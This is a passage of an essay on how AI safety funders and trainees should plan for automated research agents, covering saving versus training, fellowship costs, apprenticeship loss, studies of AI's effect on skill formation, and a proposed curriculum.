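A funder who expects cheap automated researchers soon might save the money instead of training people. If the price of agents halves every year and savings earn 5% a year, a dollar kept for two years would buy 4.4 times as much agent labour as it does today. Saving is better unless a unit of research today is worth more than 4.4 units two years from now.

The advantage of waiting is much smaller for research that still needs people. In the nonprofit's budget, a project with agents cost $4,475, including $600 for model use. If model use fell to $150 over two years, the project would still cost $4,025. With interest, a dollar saved now would then buy only 1.2 times as much research, so waiting makes sense mainly if agents will soon do the judgment and checking too.

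Funders who save their money may also have to compete with many others when they spend it later. In the spring of 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggested that a stock market listing by Anthropic would bring more money into the field than it was ready to manage. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide were making grants in AI safety, and they were already leaving promising projects unfunded.

A stronger argument for waiting is that the trainees may not be needed. If AI systems can soon do alignment research safely and well, training another group of people to run the same experiments is pointless. Companies would need few people to direct the agents, and wouldn't choose beginners. In the timing model, this is the case where the horizon arrives before the training ends, or where *k* drops to zero soon afterwards.

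But research done early can be worth more than a larger amount done late. A better honesty test is little use to a company that has already released the model. Early work also gives AI agents something to build on. Kidd of MATS argued on The Cognitive Revolution that the more researchers understand a problem, the easier it will be to hand over to AI. Kidd therefore sees a reason to start even plans that would take people decades, since AI labour might later speed them up greatly.

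The people who supervise the handover also have to be ready when it happens. If agents take over the work in a year and a supervisor needs a year's training, someone who starts training only then will be a year late. During that year, the organisation would have to leave work unchecked or hold the agents back.

If the forecasts are wrong, trained people remain useful for longer than planned. Some can also move into related work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that nearly half of the AI company jobs listed by 80,000 Hours required information security skills, but very few programmes teach these skills to people entering AI safety. It also found signs of high demand for people with both technical knowledge and policy experience. A researcher who understands how models fail a test already has some of the knowledge needed for evaluation and policy work, but would need substantial further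 study to work in security.

### Fewer implementers, more fellows

Africa thinks the field should stop paying for implementation capacity. He distinguishes carrying out clearly specified plans from open-ended technical work, such as designing a new kind of test, and recommends that grants go to the open-ended work and to formalisation. He would also invest heavily in researchers with good taste, though he has low confidence in the idea of hiring large numbers of them.

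Training programmes are still growing, and 2,000 to 2,500 people are due to finish fellowships in 2026. MATS's Summer 2026 programme was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS has moved to three fellowships a year.

MATS (2026) offers each fellow in its January 2027 cohort $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for compute. A fellow who uses the whole compute budget costs about $60,000 over the 12 weeks, more than two-thirds of it for compute. This excludes housing, meals, travel and the mentor's time.

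Africa's advice doesn't necessarily conflict with this growth, because a fellowship can teach formalisation as well as coding. The number of jobs is a more serious problem. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but MATS is unusually prestigious, and those alumni competed with far fewer graduates. If organisations have a fixed number of posts, one more fellow adds only the difference between the person they hire and the person they would have hired otherwise. Another typical programme may therefore achieve little, while one that trains research managers or security specialists could fill posts that would otherwise stay empty.

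### How juniors become seniors

A junior researcher who spends months fixing broken experiments learns how experiments go wrong. If agents do the fixing, employers may get more research now but have fewer people with good judgment later. Employers already want more seniority, and their use of agents could be shrinking the group of people who will have it.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this apprenticeship problem. In the model, novices do routine work beside an expert and pick up tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can fully write down. In the next generation, they are as skilled as the expert they worked with. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill, so they can offer the best experts only their labour in return for training, and automation makes that labour less valuable.

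Automating junior work can weaken the training of future research leads even if no junior loses a job. Suppose juniors eventually reach the skill level of the lead they work for, and the best lead, with a skill of 10, used to take four juniors to run experiments. With agents, that lead takes only one, and the other three work for leads with a skill of 6. The four juniors' average skill as future leads falls from 10 to 7. In Ide's model, output rises when employers adopt the technology but may then grow more slowly, because the best practices reach fewer people.

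Automation can also let the best leads take on more juniors than before, if agents save them enough supervision time. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the displacement of juniors better, though nobody has yet tracked which mentors the displaced juniors end up with.

Fellowships partly solve the payment problem, because a funder covers the stipend and compute that the mentor would otherwise have to find, but they don't give mentors more time. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with experienced open-source programmers. The study drew on the mentors' private mailing list and interviews with 15 mentors and administrators.

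AI helped mentors with onboarding and first reviews, but it also made newcomers' work weaker evidence of their ability. One mentor accepted an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the applicant couldn't use basic programming tools. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. Mentors spent more time checking work and grew tired of it, and one organisation left the programme because the work exceeded its capacity. The study didn't include newcomers' views, and its mailing-list evidence may overrepresent complaints. Still, safety research is even shorter of mentors, so it could lose a lot if their time goes to this kind of checking.

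An employer can protect the apprenticeship by having juniors do some work without AI, but the quality of some current work will suffer. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) simulates a firm that assigns juniors a fifth of the work its AI tools can't do and has them do it unaided. This raises the juniors' skill in 2035 from 0.39 to 0.48 on the simulation's scale. It also lowers quality on 4% of the firm's work every year, so a manager judged only on current output won't choose it. The numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the conflict between this year's results and the next generation's skill is real.

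The apprenticeship problem matters most if AI takes a long time to replace senior researchers. If AI makes them redundant in 2028, a shortage of them in 2035 is irrelevant. Preserving apprenticeships is therefore insurance in case the short forecasts are wrong.

### Learning with AI

Even when juniors keep their jobs, they may learn less if AI does the hard parts. The most direct evidence is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial with 52 programmers. Participants had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

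Anthropic gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. (The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.) The group with AI wasn't significantly faster either. The score gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had more errors to fix. Debugging is also one of the skills people need to check an agent's code.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

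| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
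| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the people who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning. The trial also lasted about an hour and tested what people knew immediately afterwards, whereas a researcher learns over months. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because people using agents don't have to think about what to ask.

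AI can also improve learning. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning classroom. The tutor made them complete the reasoning steps themselves. The paper also mentions "never-skilling", a term from medical education for trainees who rely on AI from the beginning and never develop the skill.

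Over longer periods the evidence is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI doing the work improved more slowly, except those who also appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. The likely explanation is that qualifying for those contests selects for people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly concludes from the experiments that AI help often improves immediate performance while later unaided skill stays flat or falls, depending on how people use it. It doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

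### A revised course

Nobody seems to have tested a course for safety researchers in this way, so any revised curriculum is partly guesswork. The evidence suggests keeping some hands-on execution but changing its purpose. Fellows could carry out one small experiment from start to finish without AI, including writing the scoring program and debugging. If this took a fifth of a 12-week programme of 40-hour weeks, it would use 96 hours. Agents working eight times faster would need 12, so fellows would lose 84 hours of potential research. Drills in reimplementing published methods could be dropped, since an agent will do that work in any later job.

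After that, fellows should use agents heavily, as they will at work. Before each run, they could write down what result they expect and what would change their mind, then try to explain any surprise themselves before asking the agent about it. They could also practise finding planted flaws in agents' reports. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that fellows should read the agent's code and ask questions about it, even when the code works.

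Formalisation needs more time than most technical courses would give it. A fellow could start with a vague worry, such as an assistant that misleads people without lying, and write a definition and a test for it. Other fellows and an agent would then look for behaviour that passes the test but is still worrying, or fails it for an innocent reason. Fellows could practise choosing problems by ranking research proposals and defending their rankings to several senior researchers. They would probably learn as much from the researchers' disagreements as from their answers.

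The course also needs a rule about AI that mentors can enforce. Bans are difficult to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway. The mentors Xing and colleagues interviewed found it almost impossible to tell whether AI had written a piece of code. A rule that contributors must be able to explain their work was easier to apply, and asking for explanations is also a way of teaching. Fellows should give those explanations in person.

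### A student, an engineer and a funder

If *k* is 1, a person's total contribution in the model is the horizon minus the training time, regardless of when the takeover happens.

| Horizon | Engineer, 3 months' training | Student, 1 year | Student, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 years | 4.75 | 4 | 0 |
| 24 years (about 2050) | 23.75 | 23 | 19 |

A student might still prefer five years of training if it leads to better research. Suppose the longer training raises output by 50%, so that it produces 28.5 units on the 24-year horizon, and the only other possible horizon is five years. The longer training is then the better choice only if the student thinks the 24-year horizon is more than 42% likely.

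That treats a doctorate as five years without useful research, which is too harsh. If the student produces half as much as a trained researcher from the second year on, the threshold falls to 21%. A doctorate that involves safety research from early on can be reasonable even for someone who thinks short timelines are likely, but a long course of preparation before any research is a poor bet. On the shortest timelines, a student would do better to look for a project that could matter within a year, or to consider work outside technical research.

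A mid-career engineer has the advantage of years spent debugging without agents, and three months may be enough to learn how safety experiments work. But if *T* is a year away, an engineer who then takes a job writing experiment code might contribute for only nine months before agents take over that work. Aiming from the start to check agents' work, build evaluations or work on security would be wiser. These skills also keep their value better if progress slows and the engineer returns to industry.

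A funder can prepare for several timelines at once, which is hard for one person choosing a career. Kidd described MATS's approach as a broad portfolio. In January 2026, Kidd used 2033 as a central estimate for artificial general intelligence but gave extra weight to earlier dates because they leave less time to prepare. For the next two years, the best purchases are probably experienced researchers' time, tests that agents can work against, and short courses for people who already have much of the skill. For longer horizons, funders could pay for mentoring and unaided practice, which individual employers have little reason to provide.

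A funder should also decide in advance what would justify closing a programme. The clearest sign would be agents that can do what the programme teaches, such as designing tests that researchers can use without fixing them first. In METR's November study, models couldn't yet do this. If that changes, a programme with three cohorts a year can adjust within four months, but a funder who has promised five-year scholarships can't.
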